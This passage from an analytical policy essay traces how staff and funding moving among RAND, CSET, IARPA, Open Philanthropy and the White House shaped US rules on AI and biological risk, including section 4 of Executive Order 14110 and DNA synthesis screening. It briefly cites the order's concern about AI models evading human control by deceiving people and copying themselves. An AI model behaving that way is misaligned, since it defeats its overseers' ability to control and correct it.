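Open Philanthropy later gave $2.5 million for the training programme and research fund, and $6 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center, which Alstott founded. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, part of it for a new centre on China.

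RAND's revenue was more than $350 million a year, so even $30 million was less than a tenth of one year's income. But Matheny could spend the gifts at his discretion, whereas government sponsors choose the questions for much of RAND's other work. When Good Ventures explained the April gift, it praised his work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. The funder had paid for his work at CSET and was now paying for his work at RAND, which supports the critics' view that the careers and the grants were connected.

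Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, said that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET's spokesperson also claimed complete independence in its research and recommendations. Such rules can stop a donor from changing a report, but they make much less difference if the donor picks a leader who already shares its concerns and lets him choose the subjects.

### How biological weapons entered the argument

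In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his written testimony to the Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, Alstott (2023) warned that existing AI could help people without government backing carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Without safeguards, he wrote, AI would eventually let a single person kill millions. He also worried about cyberweapons, nuclear weapons and "progressively more general intelligence", but he explained only the biological danger at length.

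Bordelon reported that the message had worked, citing Romney's remark that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The hearing record weakens this evidence, because Romney had said before any of the witnesses spoke that he was more terrified about AI than hopeful. The chair, Maggie Hassan, had also already raised the danger of terrorists using AI to develop unconventional weapons. She later said that a researcher had told senators the previous week that his team had spent $800 and a few hours getting instructions for a biological weapon from Meta's AI.

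When Hassan asked about this danger, Alstott was more cautious than in his prepared statement. He said researchers were still working out how large the risk was. RAND hadn't finished comparing teams that planned an attack with AI to teams that planned one without it. The early studies of this kind that Pannu and colleagues reviewed found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Alstott had good reasons to expect later models to be more dangerous, but he told senators what existing models could do before RAND had finished measuring it.

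Dewey Murdick, a former IARPA official who ran CSET at the time, testified alongside him and disagreed about the priority. He told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that information about dangerous pathogens was already so easy to get that other measures, such as screening DNA sequences, probably mattered more than chatbots. He also said that superintelligent AI did not exist and that nobody really knew how to build it, though he wanted researchers to watch for it. Murdick played down the network's best-known example even though CSET depended on Open Philanthropy far more than RAND did, which counts against Raji's description of the network as "so homogenous" in its ideology.

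Allen, the third witness, approached the subject through the history of weapons. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s the Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo failed to build a working biological weapon but completed many of the steps with only a handful of scientists. Allen expected such weapons to keep getting cheaper and easier to build. He also warned that AI might help people design pathogens missing from the lists that biosecurity rules rely on. Someone with a defence background could make most of this argument without any interest in human extinction.

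Congress was hearing the same warning from other sources. In Senate testimony that March, Matheny (2023) had listed the design of advanced biological weapons among the threats from AI. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators that AI might help people carry out biological attacks within a few years. *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023) reports that he cited a six-month study with biosecurity experts. By 19 July, members of Congress had also introduced bills on gene synthesis and on the biosecurity risks of AI (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Center for Health Security applauds the introduction of 2 critical bills*, 2023).

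So Alstott did not introduce senators to the idea. The critics can reply, with some justification, that Matheny and Anthropic belonged to the same network, since Moskovitz had invested in the company. But the more broadly they define the network, the less their argument depends on anyone having changed jobs. If Amodei persuaded senators, he did so as the head of an AI company.

### A plan for licences

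Earlier, on 19 April 2023, Alstott had emailed his most ambitious proposal, a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, to several members of the Omidyar Network. The network is a group of policy organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. According to Bordelon, the aim was to persuade Congress to pass requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems.

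Alstott described the plan as "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the plan wasn't final. Policy writers often circulate unfinished drafts privately. But RAND received its first gift from Open Philanthropy for work on technology policy that same month, and the secrecy made the episode look worse than an ordinary policy paper would have.

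The timing is weak evidence that the gift produced the plan. Alstott had worked on technology risks in the White House before he joined RAND, and his detailed proposal, which he had already shown to 40 people, had probably taken some time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also called for licences, and Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley included them in their legislative framework.

### What section 4 of the executive order required

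President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Critics see RAND's influence in Section 4, on safety and security. That section relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, general AI model that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deceiving people.

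The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing these models or planning to. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished weights from theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous abilities. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, they had to include any results about biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

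Until Commerce set other thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in total. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full capacity.

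Other parts of section 4 gave security departments work on AI and biology. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommend ways to oversee dangerous models. The Department of Energy had to develop tests for these and other threats. The Department of Defense had to commission a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity.

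OSTP had to write a framework that encouraged suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life sciences research then had to require the scientists they supported to buy from suppliers that followed it. A supplier could ignore the framework, but it would risk losing customers who depended on federal money.

All this is good evidence that AI-risk framing had entered national security policy. The order treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe, and biological weapons were prominent throughout section 4. The examples about deception and self-copying are more distinctive of that framing, because an official worried only about terrorists or China would have had less reason to include them. Anthropic's first scaling policy used a similar test for self-copying, so RAND isn't the only plausible source.

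### Cruz's claim about the six recommendations

In September 2024 Senator Cruz wrote to Matheny to demand details of RAND's part in the order. His letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) claimed that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony, given six weeks before the order. The table compares the testimony with the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 required | Match |
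|---|---|---|
| Report large computing clusters, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Owners had to report clusters. Commerce had to propose identity checks, but only for foreign customers. There was no minimum standard of security. | Partial |
| Make developers of frontier models protect them from theft | Developers had to report their protections. There was no minimum standard. | Partial |
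| Have independent assessors check frontier models, and hold back unsafe ones | Developers had to report their own test results. Nobody gained the power to block a release. | No |
| Create a safe harbor where companies and government can share safety problems | The provisions on reporting, infrastructure and weapons contained no such protection. | No |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and devices to check their customers | OSTP had to set out ways to screen customers and encourage suppliers to use them. | Partial |
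| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | OSTP had to encourage screening, and agencies had to make it a condition of research funding. There was no set length. | Partial |

Cruz's claim is wrong if "captures" means that the order adopted the recommendations, because the order included four only in weaker form and left out two. On a more generous reading, the order addressed the subject of every recommendation except the safe harbor, since it at least required companies to report their safety tests.

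The biggest difference between Alstott's proposal and Biden's order was over independent assessment. Alstott told the hearing that the government needed a body able to give a model "a green light or a red light", and compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Under the order, a company that reported alarming results could still release its model. Biden may have left out a power to block models because it would probably have needed a new law.

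The order's limit for clusters was also looser than the one Alstott suggested, which was reports from clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips. A leading AI chip in 2023 could perform very roughly 10^15 operations per second, so the order's limit would have meant tens of thousands of chips, perhaps 100,000.

However, Alstott suggested 10^26 operations as a possible threshold for security rules, and the order used the same number for its reporting rules. The White House may have taken the figure from RAND. But if RAND staff were already discussing the order with officials in September, Alstott could equally have heard it from the officials, or both could have taken it from someone else.

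Cruz also exaggerated the order's reach. He wrote that it let officials monitor every company that was developing an AI model or even considering it, but the reporting rules covered only the most powerful models. Alstott had described the threshold, 10^26 operations, as several times more computing than anyone had yet used. Cruz saw section 4 as a plan to control speech, but its reporting rules dealt with weapons, hacking and security. A separate part on labelling AI-generated content was closer to his complaint.

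### RAND's part in the drafting

Bordelon's second Politico investigation, *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order* (December 2023), is better evidence of RAND's influence. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, he reported that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4 of the order. Alstott was RAND's senior information scientist when he testified. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

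Both descriptions are consistent with RAND having helped, but they differ on how much it wrote. Comparing RAND's drafts with the signed order would settle much of the disagreement. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's assistance. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which could be true even if his staff sent drafts.

Sella Nevo, who then ran RAND's centre for biological threats, found Politico's tone conspiratorial. He told VentureBeat that RAND's job was to give policymakers research and analysis, as it had for decades. He said neither he nor his centre had been directly involved in the order or had known about it, though their work might have indirectly influenced some parts. He also said the provisions on protecting model weights had appeared in voluntary commitments that the White House announced months before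 his team's report on the subject.

If Nevo is right, at least one provision that looks like RAND's work was already White House policy. RAND may still have helped turn it from a voluntary promise into a reporting requirement. Alstott had worked in the White House, so he knew how its offices operated and probably knew some of the people there. This is the most plausible way his move mattered, because officials are more likely to use a draft from a former colleague than one from a stranger.

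RAND did not write the whole order. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of the White House aide Bruce Reed, credits him with leading the order's creation. Reed explained his fears about generative AI by talking about people losing the ability to tell what is real, a concern closer to the critics' than to Alstott's. The order's principles also covered discrimination, workers, consumers and privacy, subjects that critics had feared talk of catastrophe would push off the agenda.

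The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that the network changed policy. People at RAND helped draft rules on AI and biological risk, and several resemble what Alstott had publicly recommended. It is unclear how different section 4 would have been without them, because AI companies, senators and biosecurity groups were pressing for some of the same things.

### Whether the donors stood to gain

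The claim that donors gain rests on real financial and personal ties beyond Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, in 2016. A year later, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated Open Philanthropy's grant to launch CSET and leads its AI governance grantmaking, was one of Anthropic's four board members in October 2023. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

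Cruz went further and called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. This is wrong, because most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and neither company controlled it. Levine said that Open Philanthropy's money for OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

Raji and Venkatasubramanian argued that licences would help the leading companies because few others could meet the requirements. Levine replied that rules for frontier models would put costs on OpenAI and Anthropic that smaller developers would avoid. Both could be right, because a company that never trains a frontier model would pay nothing, while one trying to catch up with the leaders would face a new expense just as it became a serious competitor.

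The companies disagreed about licences. Altman wanted them, but in June 2023 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". Moskovitz had money in Anthropic, so if the network was promoting licences to raise the value of his investment, one of the company's founders was publicly arguing against them.

Moskovitz told Politico that any returns from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved the stake to his charity. He would then not profit personally from rules that helped the company, but his charity would have more to spend on the causes he cares about, including AI risk. Skaggs's demand for disclosure makes sense even if Moskovitz's motives were sincere, because an office that takes on a fellow should know who is paying the fellow and what the funder hopes to achieve.

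Nothing in the two investigations or Cruz's letter shows a donor asking for a policy in order to make money. The simpler explanation is that Moskovitz and Tuna paid for work on AI risk because they believed in it, and that the people they funded mostly did too. Biden's order did not include licensing, the policy that critics most expected to enrich the leading AI companies.

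## Two views on which the moves themselves changed little

The arguments about biosecurity norms and AI-risk framing both assume that an idea started in one field and a mover took it to the other. Two alternative explanations do not need that assumption. The first, common origin, is that many movers belonged to a single community that worried about both engineered pandemics and advanced AI, so neither field had to import the idea. This broadens the argument that funders were responsible by including shared training and workplaces as well as money. The second, institutional demand, is that biodefense bodies are supposed to examine any technology that could help an attacker, so they might eventually have examined AI no matter who worked for them.

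### Shared training and money

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and in its first years it concentrated on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts a book and a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks among the institute's key early achievements. AI was one of several topics at the conference.

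AI became one of the institute's main subjects partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012 and also studied biological risk.

Matheny was at the institute before he joined IARPA in about 2009, so he probably encountered AI there as one danger among several, which fits the order in which his worries developed. Sandbrink presumably arrived later, when AI was already one of the institute's best-known subjects.

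The Future of Humanity Institute aimed to find neglected topics, show that researchers could make progress on them, and then hand them to others. In its 2024 closing statement, it claimed some success, saying that AI labs, government agencies and nonprofits now pursued its topics. But the institute was judging its own influence, and Sandberg, who worked there, warns that his history of it is neither unbiased nor complete.

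Sandbrink and Gopal were also both fellows of the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative at Johns Hopkins, which brings together people early in their careers for workshops and introduces them to senior experts. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* records a grant of $2.744 million for the fellowship in October 2016. Open Philanthropy thought biosecurity had too few people, and hoped the fellowship would eventually help better-qualified people into government leadership positions. In making the grant, it relied partly on the opinion of its biosecurity programme officer, Jaime Yassif, who had been a fellow in 2012.

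The Defense Department had paid for the fellowship's first five years for its own reasons, and Open Philanthropy took over the existing network. This weakens the impression of a small group of people who trained, funded and recommended one another.

The fellowship is also too broad for membership to show agreement about AI. By the end of 2023 it had more than 300 alumni from government, industry and universities, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2023). The next class included someone from the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

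The way Open Philanthropy grouped its work is better evidence of a common origin. Its website listed biosecurity, risks from advanced AI, and forecasting under one heading, "Global Catastrophic Risks". Matheny discussed similar subjects at Harvard in 2017, and RAND later put all three in one division.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and later ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. In August 2025 Wiblin, a podcast host, asked him why he worked on biology rather than AI. Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatened human survival at 1 to 3 percent. He said that even someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 30 percent could reasonably choose biology, because the problem was more neglected and he thought it very tractable. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on the worst biological threats.

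Snyder-Beattie was comparing two dangers on the same list to decide where he would be most useful. He already knew about AI risk, so he did not need to hear about it from someone who had left an AI company, and he would not have first learned of it by joining one.

### The NTI statement of July 2025

NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, the joint statement that Guerra signed in July 2025, shows how far this agreement had spread. Its 43 signatories include five of the fifteen movers (Cameron, Gopal, Guerra, Relman and Sandbrink), along with Yassif, Inglesby, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The statement lists Gopal's affiliation as Anthropic, which is clearer evidence that she joined the company than the research post she co-wrote.

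The signatories warned that AI could make a known kind of weapon easier to build, and could also make it possible to create pathogens worse than any in nature. They thought such pathogens might be only a few years away without better safeguards. AI could also help an attacker get past synthesis screening or disease surveillance. They were concerned about AI agents, which carry out many steps of research on their own, because an agent might unintentionally create a hazard while pursuing a scientific goal.

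The signatories called for "governance mechanisms" and "technical guardrails" but did not specify what these should be, so people who disagreed about licences or publication could have signed.

Many signatories also have no obvious connection with Oxford or Open Philanthropy. They include scientists from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Nigeria's biotechnology agency, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA. NTI's forum exists to bring such people together, so they may have reached their agreement there. The statement is good evidence of a shared worry, but AI companies had been testing for biological risk for about two years by then, so it is weak evidence of where the worry started.

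### Movers from outside, and disagreements inside

Guerra's account of her career doesn't fit the common-origin view well. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), she says she trained in cancer research and then went into policy. About six months after she started a federal job, Covid-19 arrived and she decided to work on preventing pandemics. She went on to OSTP and then to NIST. She had left NIST by the time of the podcast, so it also supports this order of jobs, which her biographies left unclear.

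Guerra later joined the network, as a fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks and then at RAND. But she says that a pandemic brought her into biosecurity and that government work taught her about the risks of AI. Arnett also fits this view poorly, since she had assessed weapons threats for the government before she did similar work at OpenAI.

Some scientists reject the community's way of thinking and don't seem worried about AI in general, but still want defences against AI-designed pathogens. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a bioengineering researcher argues against both the "AI doomer", who expects a superintelligence to invent a virus that ends civilisation, and biologists who think AI adds nothing. The researcher thinks AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but can't invent one from nothing. On this account, most of the defence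 against AI-assisted attacks would be ordinary preparation for pandemics of known viruses.

Members of the community also disagreed about what to do. Yassif had a doctorate in biophysics and had worked at the Defense Department before joining Open Philanthropy, where she recommended about $40 million in biosecurity grants. She then moved to NTI. She told 80,000 Hours, whose podcast is popular with effective altruists, that she agreed with them that engineered pathogens were more likely than natural ones to cause a global catastrophe.

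But she thought effective altruists were too keen to find one solution hundreds of times better than the rest. She preferred several layers of defence, each of which would reduce the risk even if it was imperfect. She also disagreed with people in the community who thought governments posed a greater biological threat than terrorists or other private groups, and said it was too early to ignore either.

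This disagreement affects how much chatbots matter. A government that wants a biological weapon can hire scientists, so a chatbot's advice is probably most useful to a small group that can't. Someone who worried mainly about governments would have less reason to prioritize testing chatbots, even if they took AI risk seriously.

Yassif's other complaint was that effective altruists liked technical fixes partly because these spared them the work of building coalitions and changing institutions. Snyder-Beattie later led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work. He wanted to stockpile reusable face masks that cost about $10 and last 20 years in storage. He also proposed filling buildings with a vapour that kills airborne microbes and looking for unknown pathogens in wastewater, to allow time to develop a cure. He liked that philanthropists could buy 30 million masks for about $300 million even if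 governments did nothing. His plan has several layers, as Yassif would want, but it depends much less on persuading institutions.

A common origin can therefore explain why many of these people put engineered pandemics and AI on the same list of risks, but it explains much less about which measures they proposed. The NTI signatories, Snyder-Beattie and Anthropic's safety staff all worried about AI-assisted pathogens, but no one could have predicted both the face masks and the AI Safety Levels from that worry alone.

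If Matheny and others took a shared worry from Oxford to institutions that could act on it, their moves still mattered a great deal, even though they weren't carrying a biosecurity idea into AI or an AI idea into security. In its early years the Future of Humanity Institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and no power over intelligence budgets or a company's tests. Matheny could add questions about misuse to IARPA's funding decisions only because he had gone to work there.

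### Officials who came to AI through biodefense

Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser from 2021 to 2025. She had spent about 40 years trying to prevent the spread and use of nuclear weapons, and she didn't come to AI through the AI-risk community. In *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, Goldsmith interviewed her about how her work had changed. She began working on biology around 2014 or 2015, when the gene-editing tool CRISPR became powerful enough for officials to ask whether an enemy could use it as a weapon. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, she saw the risks grow much faster.

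Her interest in CRISPR is some of the best evidence for institutional demand. Security officials had asked about gene editing for the same reason they later asked about AI, and they didn't need a theory of superintelligence to ask.

In August 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published the result of about a year's work under her leadership. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual ways of deterring an attack are no longer enough. Threatening to retaliate works only if the government can find out who was responsible, and even then it may not deter a lone attacker. The paper proposes that the government discourage attackers by making an attack less likely to succeed, which would mean detecting an outbreak early, tracing its source and having treatments ready quickly.

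For AI, they want Congress to regulate models and automated laboratories above set levels of computing power and biological ability. Developers would have to test models for biological risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A federal body such as CAISI would set the testing standards. Companies that used independent audits and strong safeguards could get tax credits, preference in government contracts and some legal protection.

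Sherwood-Randall and her colleagues would also make synthesis screening compulsory and base it on what a sequence does. Another proposal is to turn FELIX, an IARPA research programme on detecting signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service for tracing attacks. This would put an idea IARPA had paid for into regular use without depending on any former IARPA managers.

Sherwood-Randall told Goldsmith that work that once needed a doctorate and a secret government laboratory could now be done with "a laptop and an AI account". That is an exaggeration, and she then conceded that an attacker still needs some knowledge and a way to make the pathogen. Goldsmith pointed out that her examples, such as terrorists releasing an engineered virus, were possible before ChatGPT. She answered that AI models spread knowledge more widely, help people design pathogens nobody has seen, and are becoming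 available almost everywhere, but she couldn't say how much more dangerous they made a lone attacker.

She also cited 16 new viruses that researchers had recently made. These were probably the AI-designed viruses that RAND describes in its podcast, which infect bacteria, not people. Her most specific worry was about cloud laboratories, which run experiments to order. An AI agent could order a virus from one, and the laboratory might make it without anyone checking.

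Raj Panjabi, a physician, came to the subject from pandemic response. In 2023, when he was the top biosecurity official in the White House, he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because his team had already agreed that the warning sign would be sustained person-to-person spread. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms and found no more cases than expected.

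In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (October 2026), Panjabi wants officials to prepare for AI in the same way, by agreeing on warning signs and actions in advance. The table lists his proposals.

| Warning sign | Action he pairs with it |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert | Independent evaluators test models before release |
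| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Biological design tools mark their output so that investigators can trace it |
| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | More screening by DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories, and of benchtop machines that make DNA |

His reason is that an attacker who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory to make a weapon, so he thinks governments should watch for signs that AI is helping people overcome those barriers. He also objected that a voluntary accord AI companies had just signed at the White House largely let them decide when a risk had become serious. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup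 Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

Panjabi goes too far when he writes that nobody has applied this discipline to AI and biology. Anthropic had already tied precautions to test results in 2023, and Pannu and colleagues had asked developers to choose their limits in advance. The actions he proposes also differ from the flu example. Buying vaccines would have been a response to a pandemic, whereas independent tests and traceable sequences would mostly help officials notice the warning sign. He adds to the companies' own policies the idea that outsiders should do the checking.

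Panjabi says he learned the rule from handling outbreaks, and Anthropic had already written a similar one for its models. Institutional demand would predict this resemblance, because people responsible for an uncertain danger have good reason to decide beforehand what would make them act. But Panjabi wrote three years after Anthropic did, so his article can't show that he reached the rule independently.

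He also serves on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior policymakers founded in 2014. The commission keeps a list of technologies it thinks the United States needs for biodefense, and it added AI as the sixteenth after a meeting in June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. The commission's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) explains that language models can now give useful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. The commission wants investment in safeguards, model testing, and AI for diagnosing disease and developing treatments.

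The British government has a similar mixture of aims. As part of its wider work on biological security, it is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money to detect threats earlier and speed up vaccine development. According to the government text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, mostly in credits and access to their models. The government was responsible for biological security before chatbots existed, but the companies now help decide what it can do about AI.

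### What a mandate leaves to people

An institution's mandate determines what its staff watch, but they still decide how early to look and how to judge what they find. The biodefense commission existed for twelve years before it made AI a priority. By then ChatGPT had been out for more than three years, and President Trump had revoked an order by President Biden that dealt at length with AI and biological weapons. Matheny had publicly discussed AI accidents in 2017.

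A biosecurity workshop summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research (2026) gives a similar impression. It describes the intersection of AI and biology as a "boutique issue" two years earlier and "center stage" by 2026. This was one workshop's judgement, but it suggests that many people responsible for biosecurity paid little attention to AI even after frontier labs had started testing for biological risks. Institutional demand may explain why they eventually did, but individuals could have made a difference in the several years before that.

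Individuals also chose how to persuade people. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a small box of test tubes to a briefing for White House officials. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe.

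RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) says Casagrande's box gave security officials a powerful demonstration of how quickly AI had removed barriers to making such weapons. But it was poor evidence of what a novice could do, because Casagrande was an expert and nobody had tried to assemble the virus. The later laboratory trial of 153 novices tested this much better, and found no significant difference between people with and without AI. Officials who had seen only the trial might have been less alarmed than those who had seen only the box, even though they all had the same duty to protect the country.

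The Belfer report is less independent of the people who moved than its leader's career suggests. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues name Matheny and Cameron in their core advisory group and thank Buchanan, Relman and Romanik for their insights. Cameron also wrote on tracing attacks and on global cooperation. Sherwood-Randall also consulted frontier labs, and told Goldsmith that the companies wanted clear guidelines for testing.

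The proposal to regulate models above a set amount of computing power looks particularly borrowed, because it resembles the reporting rules in Biden's order and nothing in nuclear security or public health would obviously have suggested it. Sherwood-Randall's old job can explain why she thought AI was her business, but she probably needed people who knew AI policy to tell her what to do about it.

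A duty also needs someone to carry it out. Former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that after the White House biosecurity team shrank in 2025, at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

### What each view predicts

Common origin and institutional demand predict different timing. If common origin is right, people should have worried about AI before they took their posts and before any model could do much harm. Bostrom's AI chapter and Matheny's 2017 talk fit this prediction. Under institutional demand, officials would have become interested in each technology as it became dangerous, as Sherwood-Randall did with CRISPR and then AI.

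The two views also lead us to expect different dangers in policy. Panjabi's warning signs all concern biology, and so do the Belfer report's main proposals for AI models, as we would expect from institutional demand. Biden's order also covered deception and self-copying, which is easier to explain by common origin.

The best check on the institutional-demand explanation would be a biodefense body with no links to the AI-risk community. If such a body had started testing AI models early, using its own methods, the people who moved would seem much less important. Among American bodies, the commission is the closest to this case, but it acted late, and by 2026 its members had almost certainly heard the community's arguments.

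Departures should also have different effects under the two views. If the work came from institutional demand, an agency should keep examining AI after the people who started the work leave, as long as it still has the duty to do so and enough staff. If the work depended on a shared community, it should shrink at the agency and continue wherever those people go next.

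## Which came first, the people or the ideas?

If an idea appears in an institution after a particular person arrives, that is weak evidence that the person brought it, because the institution may have had the idea already or got it from somebody else. Yet someone cites this kind of evidence in most disputes about the movers. A stricter test has four conditions: the mover held the idea before changing jobs, it was absent from the new employer's documents before the mover arrived, it appeared there afterwards, and the mover is credited by insiders or in drafts.

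The first question excludes people who learned an idea in the new job. The second excludes cases like CAISI's search for a biologist to lead its evaluations, where the employer had decided on the work before it chose the person. A "yes" to the second question is always provisional, because a single older document could show that the employer already had the idea, and ruling that out would mean searching everything the employer had written.

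If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the person who moved didn't introduce the idea, but may still have given it more weight. Only the fourth question is directly about cause, and it is the hardest to answer because institutions rarely publish drafts and the people involved may want to exaggerate their part or play it down.

### Synthesis screening before the AI companies

In June 2026, the heads of several frontier labs asked Congress to make synthesis screening compulsory. Their letter, published by the Foundation for American Innovation as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), traces the concern about DNA orders to the first published methods for rebuilding viruses from strands of DNA, more than two decades earlier. In 2009, companies that sold synthetic DNA formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to develop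 voluntary safeguards.

The US Department of Health and Human Services followed in 2010 with guidance for companies that sell double-stranded DNA. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the department advised them to compare every stretch of 200 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) with large databases and look for the best match.

This method works best for pathogens that are already listed. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 63 agents and toxins on the main US control list, or about 150 including export-controlled items. A newly designed pathogen would be on neither list.

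IARPA tried to solve this problem with a programme called Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats, or Fun GCAT. The agency asked for proposals in September 2016, while Matheny was director, and its notice listed John Julias as the contact (IARPA, 2016). Julias, a biologist, managed the programme with a budget of more than $50 million.

Fun GCAT's researchers built software to determine which organism a DNA sequence came from, what the sequence did and how dangerous it was. The software used neural networks that learned the patterns shared by sequences with similar origins and functions, so it didn't depend on a look-up table of known threats. The researchers also developed tests in living cells to find genes that disrupt the immune system, and discovered new functions for dozens of virus genes.

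According to IARPA's *Fun GCAT*, the software performed steadily even on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs and was 500 times more computationally efficient than the best existing tools. These are IARPA's claims about a programme it paid for, though the programme's testing partners included three national laboratories and the Army's infectious disease institute. IARPA extended the programme's planned end from October 2020 to September 2022.

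Fun GCAT's purpose was biosecurity in the ordinary sense. At the public launch in January 2018, Julias justified the program by saying that biotechnology could be misused deliberately or by accident, as quoted in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Fun GCAT program*. AI was a tool for catching dangerous sequences, and people could support the work without fearing AI.

### From Fun GCAT to the White House

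Matheny clearly supported better screening before he joined the White House in March 2021, since he had described Fun GCAT to an audience at Harvard in 2017. But the federal government had recommended screening eleven years before he arrived. He can't have introduced the general idea, though he could have helped to strengthen it.

Federal policy became stronger after Matheny arrived at the White House. According to *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy recommended better screening of synthesis orders and a way to report suspicious ones. Matheny worked in the White House until June of that year, so he may have contributed. Beth Cameron is at least as likely to have contributed, because she was the NSC's senior director for biodefense until February 2022 and the strategy was much closer to her job than to his. Either of them could have cared about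 screening without coming from an AI institution.

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told OSTP to write a screening framework. OSTP released it on 29 April 2024, almost two years after Matheny left. According to a federal form reproduced by OMB.report, suppliers who follow the framework check orders for dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. They also declare that they follow it, either on a public website or to federally funded customers who ask.

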